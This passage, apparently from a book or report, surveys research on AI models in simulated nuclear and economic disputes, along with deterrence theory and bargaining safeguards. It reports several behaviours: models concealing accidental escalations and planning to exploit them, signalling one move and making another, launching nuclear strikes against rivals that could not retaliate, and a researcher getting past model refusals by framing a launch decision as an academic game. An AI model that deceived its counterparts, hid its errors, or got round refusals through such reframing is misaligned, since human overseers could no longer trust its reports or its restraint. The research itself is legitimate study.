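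The clearest sign of AI's progress in this field is a joint statement of 5 December 2026, in which Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, several years sooner than they had planned.

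The companies revealed that the weaknesses exist without revealing how to exploit them, whereas showing a software weapon usually makes it useless afterward. Their approach gives defenders a reason to hurry while giving attackers as little help as possible. A rival laboratory still learns that there is something to find and that two teams found it independently within months, and the statement points out that American laboratories are not the only ones. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* also raises the danger that hackers could steal such discoveries from the companies.

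Cryptographic weaknesses also take longer to repair than ordinary flaws, and repairing them doesn't protect encrypted messages that have already been copied. The NSA warned on 2 December that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read once they had the means. These weaknesses can therefore keep much of their value to spies after they become public, even as they become less useful for breaking into live systems because owners change their encryption.

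Keeping the dates secret also has a drawback. A foreign government cannot tell how long Washington has known about the weaknesses or whether American agencies have used them, so it may assume the worst about its own communications. Anyone else who has found the same weaknesses has limited time to use them, because fewer systems remain open to attack as more move to the new standards. They face the same choice as the players in Cyber Surprise, who were losing their access to Chinese networks.

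## How AI agents behave in simulated disputes

In the CSIS exercise, an AI model played one side of a war against people. Researchers have also let AI models play every side, so that they can run a dispute many times and read what each player wrote before it moved. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put copies of a language model, an AI system trained mainly on text, in charge of eight invented countries for 14 turns. Most of the five models they tested this way escalated, often suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict. Some started arms races, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed considerably with the details of the scenario.

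Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) covers much longer disputes, in which each player can build a reputation and exploit the other's. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

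### The rules of the crisis game

Two invented countries, Alpha and Beta, loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, while Beta has 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Alpha is therefore stronger at the nuclear levels of escalation and Beta at the conventional ones. They fight over territory, and Alpha is the aggressor in every game.

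On each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its rival's next move, then chooses a signal and an action. The signal is a public statement of what the model intends to do, but the action doesn't have to match it. Both players choose at the same moment, whereas players of the island game could wait to see what the other did. On later turns, each model sees a record of how its rival's signals compared with its actions.

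The game offers 30 actions, adapted from Kahn's ladder. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to where they started. Eleven more stop short of nuclear weapons, from a formal protest to all-out conventional war. The last ten involve nuclear weapons, from announcing that their use is under consideration to destroying the rival's capital and cities. The models read descriptions of the actions but don't see the number assigned to each, which ranges from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

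The player with the higher number gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a player that gets 5 points ahead wins at once. Any nuclear-level action has a 5 to 15 percent chance of going wrong, in which case the game replaces it with an action one to three rungs higher. Only the player whose action went wrong learns that it was an accident.

### Winning by climbing first

Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. The table leaves out the three games that models played against themselves.

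| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

In games without a deadline, Claude won every time by moving to high rungs of the escalation ladder before its rival was willing to. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. Once the conflict became nuclear, it usually did more than it had announced. It often threatened the rival's cities but never chose to destroy them.

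GPT-5.2 signalled restraint in these games and acted with restraint. Its rivals believed the signals and pushed harder because of them. GPT-5.2 lost all four games even though, by Payne's account, it had the larger share of nuclear strength, 57 percent to 43. Escalation dominance depends on what the rival expects, and its rivals did not expect GPT-5.2 to use its advantage. In one game, Claude applied similar reasoning to itself, writing that its opponents "have escalation dominance because they're willing to accept higher risks than I am". On turn 40, the last possible turn, Claude signalled that it would only move nuclear weapons closer to the front, but it instead threatened GPT-5.2's cities, demanded surrender, and won.

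Under deadlines, GPT-5.2's typical highest action rose from 175 (deploying battlefield nuclear weapons) to 900 (beyond threatening the rival's cities). In a 12-turn standoff, Claude entered turn 11 leading by almost 4 of the 5 points it needed, and wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve might be cracking. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright. In another game, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as a bluff just before GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes.

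A known last turn can make escalation worthwhile even for a player that would otherwise hold back. Suppose that escalating gains a player 10, but the rival will answer with 80 percent probability, which would make the player lose 15. If more turns remain, the expected value of escalating is 10 − 0.8 × 15 = −2. On the last turn the rival cannot answer, so the value is 10. A player that is behind has a further reason to escalate, because holding back on the last turn means certain defeat. This makes conceding worse in the resolve formula, so the player will accept more risk. GPT-5.2 gave the prospect of certain defeat as its reason for using a nuclear weapon on the final turn of a contest over minerals.

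Claude's dominance therefore lasted only while its rival could wait, and a deadline ended it. The lead changed hands in 17 of the 21 games, and in eight of them the eventual winner had been well behind. Miles warned that a weaker side might escalate as a gamble, and several of these players did so successfully.

### What the rules rewarded

Escalation succeeded partly because the scoring rewarded it. Any player that chose a more escalatory action than its rival gained territory, even if its army was weaker. Concessions had negative values, so a player that made one would lose territory to a rival that merely stayed where it was. The scenario texts also encouraged escalation. Players read in one that backing down would make allies defect, and in another that the side that struck first would probably survive while the other faced annihilation.

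No model chose any of the eight concessions in about 650 moves. Their most accommodating move was to return their forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Payne finds this alarming, and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models thought any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules gave a model nothing in return for withdrawing its forces, whereas Khrushchev got an American promise not to invade Cuba when he withdrew his missiles.

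Another rule rewarded the first use of a nuclear weapon by making threats score higher afterwards. Until a player had used one, the game scored a threat against cities as 350 rather than 850 or 950. All-out conventional war scored 100, so such a threat put a player 250 points ahead of a rival fighting that way before any nuclear use, and at least 750 points ahead afterwards. The rule was meant to stop players from winning through threats alone.

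GPT-5.2's reversal was probably not luck, even though it played only 12 games. If deadlines had made no difference and its six wins had fallen at random among those games, the chance that all six would be games with deadlines is about 3 percent. The larger problem is that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, including one about the survival of the government and one about an imminent nuclear attack, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. He does mention that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the nuclear-attack scenario that did not enforce the deadline, so the deadline itself seems to have mattered.

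The experiment also can't show whether dominance prevents disputes, because every game began with a dispute. Like the data on nuclear crises, it shows only who prevailed after deterrence had failed.

### Whether threats made anyone back down

Opponents stepped down after only 25 percent of the nuclear-level moves in Payne's games. They did so even less often after moves at level 450 or above, where the use of nuclear weapons begins. Payne gives that rate as 18 percent in one place and as 14 percent (4 of 28 cases) in another. *Shall we play a game*, his own summary for King's College London, applies the 25 percent figure to tactical (battlefield) weapons, but in the paper it covers all nuclear-level moves, including announcements.

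Explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that" did about as well. The models made 285 of them, and the opponent stepped down on the next turn after 27 percent. GPT-5.2 made seven times as many threats as Claude and often failed to act on them, yet their success rates were almost the same, at 27 and 29 percent. Claude's advantage therefore came from what its rivals expected it to do over the whole game.

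Without a comparison, these percentages don't show that threats fail. The nuclear threats added nothing if opponents also stepped down after 25 percent of ordinary conventional moves, but they worked fairly well if opponents did so after only 5 percent. Many of the threats were also attempts to make the other side give back territory or stop an advance already under way, which is compellence. In Sechser and Fuhrmann's historical data, nuclear weapons did not help states succeed with such demands either.

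Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, each side thought the other's threats highly credible. They reached nuclear-level actions on turn 4, and the game ended on turn 7. GPT-5.2 also rated its copy as highly credible, but that game lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling (announcing that the weapons are under consideration). Gemini's two copies distrusted each other and made nuclear moves on the first turn. With one game for each pairing, the safest reading is that credibility strengthens the effect of each player's intentions, whether aggressive or peaceful.

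Of all the pairings, the GPT-5.2 game came closest to a stable limited dispute. One side slowly lost a little territory, and neither tried to win by escalating. Like the soldiers on the Himalayan border, each held back and could see that the other was doing the same. Neither player had escalation dominance. GPT-5.2 did not show this restraint against other models once it faced a deadline.

### Accidents that nobody admitted

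Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, about what one would expect from so many risky moves. The games averaged at least 13 nuclear-level moves each, and if each move has a 10 percent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one accident in 13 moves is about 75 percent.

The prompts invited players to disclose accidents, but no model ever told its opponent about one. Some planned to exploit their accidents. After one, Gemini wrote that its rival would now overestimate its willingness to take risks, and that it could use this to hold its gains. Opponents treated accidental moves as deliberate. GPT-5.2 once attributed an accidental escalation by Claude to Claude's habit of escalating.

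Schelling's brinkmanship deters because both sides know that events may get out of hand. In these games, only the player that suffered an accident knew that it had lost control. Its rival took the accident for a deliberate hostile act, which gave it a reason to escalate. Admitting the accident might have helped, but a player that has just exaggerated its signals for ten turns is unlikely to be believed.

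The game ended in all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, on turn 4 of the scenario that said the first to strike would probably survive. The other two were accidents: GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a limited nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that one of these was a jump of three rungs, the largest the rule allows, and that the game ended immediately. Nobody could see how GPT-5.2 would have responded to starting a war by accident.

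### The 95 percent figure

Press reports mostly reduced the study to one number, 95 percent, and disagreed about what it measured. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all simulations, and Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported such use in 20 of 21 matches. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) used the figure for threats in its headline but quoted Payne using it for tactical use. The commentary *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) described it as the share of games in which at least one side signalled, which the study itself puts at 100 percent. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation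 shows* put tactical use at about 75 percent.

The paper gives 95 percent both as the share of games in which both sides signalled that they might use nuclear weapons and as the share in which at least one side used a tactical one. Both figures can be right. GPT-5.2 failed to signal in one of its 14 appearances and the other models always signalled, so both sides signalled in 20 of the 21 games. The game between GPT-5.2 and its copy never went beyond signalling, so at most 20 games could have included nuclear use. Live Science's figure is close to the average of the rates for the three models, which were 86 percent for Claude, 79 for Gemini and 64 for GPT-5.2. It measures how often individual players used nuclear weapons, which can be lower than the share of games with nuclear use because each game had two players.

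The figure for tactical use is probably somewhat too high, because Payne counts every action numbered 450 or above, including threats to destroy cities (850 or 950). Three times a player made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so a few of the 20 games may have involved no nuclear explosion.

### One question at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single decisions, with no opponent. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis. The model had to recommend one option to a named country. In the escalation scenarios, the options were to avoid escalating, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences.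 They gave each prompt to eight models five times and published about 380,000 answers in August 2026.

The models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use much less often than the players in Payne's games chose them, where at least 40 percent of all moves were at the nuclear level. Such recommendations made up 8 percent of escalation answers for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, and up to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended using a nuclear weapon in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro advised against any escalation 58 percent of the time.

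Some of the gap comes from counting games instead of answers, because a small chance per move adds up over a long game. The average game had about 32 moves, 16 for each side. If each move had only a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, 48 percent of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from the opponent and the scoring, since a player in Payne's game might have to respond to a nuclear threat made on the previous turn and would lose territory by keeping its escalation low.

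The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42 percent of prompts and Gemini on 13 percent. Jensen and colleagues used a common setting that lets a model's answers vary somewhat, and they shuffled the order of the options each time. Even so, a government that asked once would not know whether it had received the model's usual advice.

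This inconsistency would weaken deterrence but leave a risk of escalation. In the island game, Challenger stays at home only if it thinks Defender is more than 50 percent likely to escalate. DeepSeek recommended nuclear threats in 20 percent of its answers. If Challenger knew this and expected Defender to follow DeepSeek's advice, it would land, and would still face a one in five chance of a nuclear threat.

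The country the model was advising mattered more than any extra wording. Across the eight models, the rate of nuclear options was 31 percent for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries' real doctrines differ and some, like Pakistan's, threaten early nuclear use. But in war games such as the CSIS exercise, a model plays a foreign power, and if it exaggerates that power's readiness to threaten nuclear war, the people on the other side will practise against an unrealistic opponent.

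The rate rose significantly for three of the eight models when the prompts also said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike. It rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The effect on GPT-5.2 was in the same direction as in Payne's games but far smaller. When the researchers added a "none of the above" option to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 percent of escalation answers. They tended to propose combinations, such as diplomacy backed by pressure with force in reserve, which the fixed list of five options did not allow.

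The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether 8 or 23 percent is high. It also can't test escalation dominance, since no rival reacts to the model's choice.

### A dominant side with nothing to fear

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave one side complete escalation dominance. Two invented countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource, and only Alpha has nuclear weapons. If Alpha launches, it destroys Beta and wins at once, and Beta cannot retaliate. The model advises Alpha in the tenth and final round, after nine rounds of rising tension.

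Each of nine models answered 30 times in each of three situations. Alpha was either losing badly, level with Beta, or so far ahead that it would win without launching. The prompts said nothing about civilians or morality. The table shows how often five of the models launched. Its last column gives the results when the third situation was repeated in Japanese.

| Model | Losing | Level | Already winning | Already winning, in Japanese |
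|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 87% |

Several models destroyed a helpless rival to remove a small uncertainty from a contest they were already winning. Zagare argues that a dominant side keeps the peace only if it is satisfied with the status quo, and these models were not. However, the prompt told them that their leaders expected them to win, and launching was always the surest way to do so. The launches may therefore show obedience to the prompt more than any wish to attack.

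Reasoning in Japanese made Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro far less likely to launch. In a further test, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in, and this affected its launch rate more than the language of the prompt did. With an English prompt and a winning position, it launched 93 percent of the time when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral cost or millions of lives, neither of which appeared in the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons carries more associations with their victims. This is plausible but untested, and French also lowered Claude Sonnet's rate to zero when it was already winning. Five of the nine models launched in at least two-thirds of their answers in every language and situation.

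Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Models, like people, may do things in a game that they would not do in a real crisis. But the workaround shows that a user can overcome a model's reluctance by describing the decision differently, and an official who wanted a certain answer could do the same.

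GPT-5.2 took part in all three nuclear experiments. Its record depends so heavily on the set-up that no single rate describes it.

| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Crisis without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent | Rival cannot retaliate, English prompt | Every answer |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation from five options | Under 2% of answers |

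The first two figures again count threats against cities as use. Even allowing for that, a rival that inferred GPT-5.2's preferences from one of these experiments would badly mispredict its behavior in the others, and backward induction requires knowing those preferences.

### Coercion and law in a dispute over Greenland

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) simulates a dispute between allies, the American attempt to acquire Greenland from Denmark. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games. The United States is far stronger than Denmark or Greenland, but NATO's other members have to decide whether to stand up to their strongest ally, and each would rather leave that to another member.

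In simulated disputes over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9 percent of games, and the coercion prompt halved the chance of a peaceful outcome. Threatening to use superior strength made it harder to acquire the territory peacefully in the simulations.

In a test run only in English, prompts that stressed Greenland's right to decide its own future, and the rules of international law that no state may set aside, brought escalation back down to near its usual level. A reminder of the law doesn't change anyone's army or payoffs, so in a standard game it would have no effect unless the players cared about the law or expected others to enforce it. A model may respond to it for either reason, or because legal language usually appears in texts about restraint. The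 reason matters if the other side writes the prompt, because an agent that holds back when its instructions mention the law might stop holding back when a rival's message describes the same act as self-defence.

### Whether punishment deters agents

Deterrence by punishment requires an agent to expect the punishment and to behave differently because of it. Economists have long tested this on people using games with a shared fund. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to contribute. Each token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to every player. A player gets back only 0.4 of each token they contribute, so each does best by contributing nothing. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if no one contributes.

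In some versions, players can then pay 1 token to take 3 from another player. A player who keeps all 20 tokens saves 12, so free-riding leaves that player worse off if the others spend more than four tokens on punishment. But punishers lose tokens too, and in the last round they gain nothing from punishing, so by backward induction the threat isn't credible. People punish anyway, which raised the human players' average contribution in the final round from 3 tokens to about 15.

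*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) repeated the experiment with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of small models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table gives each model's size in billions of weights and its average contribution in the final round.

| Players | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 |
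| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 |

Punishment slightly lowered contributions at every model size. This is partly because three of the models punished the players who had contributed most, which gives nobody a reason to contribute more. The largest model tended to punish those who contributed little, as people usually do, but its contributions did not rise either. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" had no consistent effect.

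The models also had less to gain from punishment than people did, because they kept contributing at a steady or rising level, whereas people contribute less as they notice others free-riding. A fault in the software that read the models' answers recorded some punishments as zero, so Teo treats the total amount of punishment as a minimum. The result mostly shows that very small models don't respond to an incentive that works on people, and it provides little evidence about larger models.

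The experiment also tested whether the models reason about the end of a game. The largest model contributed more when the prompt said that the game had no fixed end, but telling it that the current round was the last made almost no difference. Stronger models do seem to notice when a game is ending. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by F. M. Affonso, which ran 25 models through 38 games and found that they stopped cooperating in the last round when the end was known. This fits the last-turn escalations in Payne's games. An agent must be able to think ahead to be deterred by future punishment, but that ability also lets it recognize when it can no longer be punished.

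### Disputes without weapons

Agents working for companies are more likely to quarrel over prices or contracts than over territory, and the evidence on such disputes comes mostly from simple games. In a 2025 study, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, collecting nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did badly against hostile opponents, while Claude adapted to each opponent. Newer models from each company behaved in broadly the same way in Payne's nuclear games without deadlines.

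A ruthless agent is not necessarily the best choice to negotiate for a company, because the models' results depended on their opponents, and a ruthless agent gains most when others are trusting. In Affonso's benchmark the rate of cooperation differed 48-fold between models, so a firm's agent could meet very different partners from one deal to the next. None of these simple games gave agents the options that matter most in a commercial dispute, such as complaining to a regulator or asking a human manager to step in. Linden could use those options when Harrow was stronger in a price war, and an agent that has them may not need to escalate.

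The newest models in these experiments date from early 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4, which won more of Payne's games than either of the other models, was released in May 2025. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won three-quarters of those with one, so its successors' behaviour can't be inferred from its record. A useful next experiment would run the same scenarios with and without a deadline, and let a player that concedes get something in return.

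## When an actor gives up or loses control of its own AI

In the simulated disputes, each AI model acted only when prompted, and any harm was to fictional countries. Real governments and companies can deliberately hand a decision to software, because a rival may be more afraid of a threat they can no longer withdraw. They can also lose control of an AI system by accident, which happened several times in 2026.

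### Threats that software carries out

Schelling's brinkmanship leaves disaster partly to chance, but a person usually still has to give the final order, and a rival may doubt that anyone would. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, argue that automation reduces this doubt, because a computer does not weigh the consequences of launching a weapon unless its designers program it to. They compare switching on an automatic launch system to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, where two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses.

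The Soviet Union built something close to this during the Cold War. Its Dead Hand system, once switched on, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who still had to decide whether to launch.

In the island game, the cautious Defender would rather fight on the island than bomb Challenger's mainland, so Challenger lands. Suppose Defender installs a system that bombs the mainland whenever troops land. Defender's preferences then no longer affect the response. Challenger gets 1 from landing and 2 from staying at home, so it stays at home.

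Sensors make mistakes, however. Let *d* be the chance that the system responds to a real landing, and *f* the chance that it bombs when nobody has landed. If Challenger gets 1 whenever the system bombs it, landing is worth 3 − 2*d* and staying at home is worth 2 − *f*. The system deters Challenger only if *d* is greater than

(1 + *f*) ÷ 2.

To deter Challenger, the system has to respond to more than half of all landings if there are no false alarms, and to more than 60 percent if there is a 20 percent chance of a false alarm. False alarms weaken deterrence because Challenger may be bombed even if it stays at home.

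Schwartz and Horowitz tested their argument in three experiments in Britain. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin first warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. He then threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. Depending on the version, either Putin would make the final decision to launch or an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected the attack.

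The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public. After the vague warning, 35 percent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat. The explicit threat also lowered support for crossing the line from 54 to 45 percent. Automating the threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by a further 12 percentage points over a threat that Putin controlled, and raised the share strongly opposed to crossing the line from 11 to 20 percent. It also raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by over 13 points.

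Schwartz and Horowitz then made the test harder by deleting a sentence that said a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. About 1,060 members of the public still found the automated threat more credible, but its extra effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. In October 2024 they tested the same wording on 117 members of Parliament, each of whom read all three versions.

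| MPs' answers | Vague warning | Putin decides | Software decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing it, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation barely changed the MPs' estimates of nuclear use or accidents, but it made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system and wanted to avoid the worst outcome, or that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The effect is small, and Schwartz and Horowitz tested only for an increase, so the result is weak evidence about the people who would make the decision.

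The scenario also removed the hardest part of making such a threat by telling respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would have to prove this to its rival, and a rival that can examine the software closely enough to be convinced may also learn how to hack it. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which many players who could hack an opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one war-game scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack.

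In these experiments, an invader made the threat to protect its invasion. Automation would therefore help an aggressor as well as a defender, and each side would have a reason to adopt it first. Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend automation. They suggest international limits on AI in nuclear command, and mention such policy commitments by China, France, Britain and the United States, but not by Russia.

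### The race to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes what happens when each side hurries to commit before the other does. He argues that an agent that chooses only by expected consequences threatens anyone who is likely to give in, and gives in to any credible threat it learns about before committing. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the other does. A commitment counts as first if the other side knows about it when choosing, regardless of which side committed earlier in time.

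Suppose two agents want the same prize. If one insists and the other yields, the one that insists gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both yield, each gets 1. If both insist, they fight and each loses 3. An agent that sees its rival already committed to insisting will yield, since 0 is better than −3. But both may commit themselves before either learns the other's choice. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is committing itself at the same moment. Committing is then worth 2 − 5*p* and holding back is worth 1 − *p*, so committing is better whenever *p* is below 25 percent. If each agent commits with a probability of 25 percent, neither gains by changing its plan, and they fight one time in 16.

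The agents can end up fighting even if they aren't greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AI systems rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use different rules for what counts as bullying. Suppose they later have to divide 100 units of something, and under their own rules one is entitled to 55 and the other to 50. Each regards the other's demand as bullying, and neither can now choose to leave it unpunished.

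Kokotajlo argues that even such capable systems may fail to see this coming, because agents would gain as a group by thinking for longer, but each gains individually by committing sooner, when it knows less. Costly fights over threats are fairly rare among people, but he argues that this may not hold for AI systems. People can't commit themselves at will, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its code. It might also be harder to retaliate against, and so have less reason to protect its reputation.

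Kokotajlo says he is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, and the record of AI agents so far gives the concern only limited support. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2's willingness to escalate changed with the deadline, which suggests that today's models don't commit themselves very firmly. But their owners can bind them. If Harrow and Linden publish orders on the same morning that their negotiating agents must never accept less than 60 percent of the profits from a joint product, the agents can't reach a deal. A waiting period in which either firm could withdraw its order after reading the other's would prevent this, but both firms would have to agree to it beforehand.

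### Moving the fight somewhere harmless

Two sides that expect their agents to clash can try to make the clash harmless. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one side better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, 2021) call such a change safe if it is an improvement no matter how the agents would have played.

In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which can demand the desert or yield it. By default the commissions send armies, because a country without an army ready can be invaded by one that has one ready. The payoffs are the same as in the commitment race above, so if both countries demand the desert, they fight a war and each loses 3.

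The parliaments can instead order both commissions to send their leaders without soldiers, and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as the war. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

| Commissions' choices | With armies | Payoffs the commissions must pursue without armies | What the countries really get without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
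| Aliceland demands, Bobbesia yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Bobbesia demands, Aliceland yields | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choices and payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands, and only the result of a clash changes. If each commission demands the desert 25 percent of the time, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know that percentage, because neither country does worse in any row.

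The plan works only if the orders bind the commissions and each side can read the other's orders. Each order must apply only if the other side gives a matching one, because a country that sent its army against an unarmed neighbour would gain 5 and the neighbour would lose 5. The commissions must also play the harmless version exactly as they would have played the real one. If Alice's commission became bolder because nobody could die, Bobbesia might get nothing in a dispute where it would otherwise have got a share.

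In a safe Pareto improvement, both sides together move the fighting to a kind of attack that does no damage. The dispute still happens, and the same side wins it. Critics of escalation dominance also expect the fighting to move to another kind of attack, but they expect the weaker rival to move it alone, and to an attack that does damage.

Countries and companies may not want agents that pursue a goal their owners don't share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study a version in which the parties play for themselves instead of using agents. Each side chooses a meaningless token, and a binding agreement fixes what they must do for each combination of tokens. In one example based on chicken, each driver loses 9 in a crash. Agreeing to toss a coin for who swerves would not help if each driver expects to win anyway. But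 the second driver can also concede completely, which gives the first driver 8 and the second driver nothing.

The second driver would never concede without compensation, but a binding agreement lets the first driver hand over part of the 8. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use such payments to build a token game in which every payoff is half the original plus 2.5. A crash now gives each driver −2 instead of −9, a driver who swerves while the other keeps going gets 3 instead of 1, and winning is still worth 5. Because all the payoffs change by the same formula, neither driver has a reason to play differently. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe improvements considerably more frequent and larger.

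*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses renegotiation. Each side submits a program that first works out what the two sides would ordinarily do. If the result is a clash and both programs contain a renegotiation clause, they replace it with an outcome that is better for both.

### Threats against something the owner doesn't care about

A language model can be given a similar instruction. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can give his AI agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to attract threats, by making it care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the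 money instead, which would cost her the same and be as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob loses nothing.

Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and tried to get models to give in to both equally often. Explaining the idea in the prompt worked badly. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked much better, and so did a three-step procedure. In that procedure, a model detects the threat to burn money, translates it into the ordinary threat it replaces, and answers the translation in a fresh conversation. The model that answers sees only the translated threat, so it can't become bolder from knowing that the original is harmless.

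A surrogate goal can also distort other decisions, for example by making an agent waste resources to stop an artist burning banknotes. Oesterheld and colleagues tested for this in 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody made a threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent for fine-tuning.

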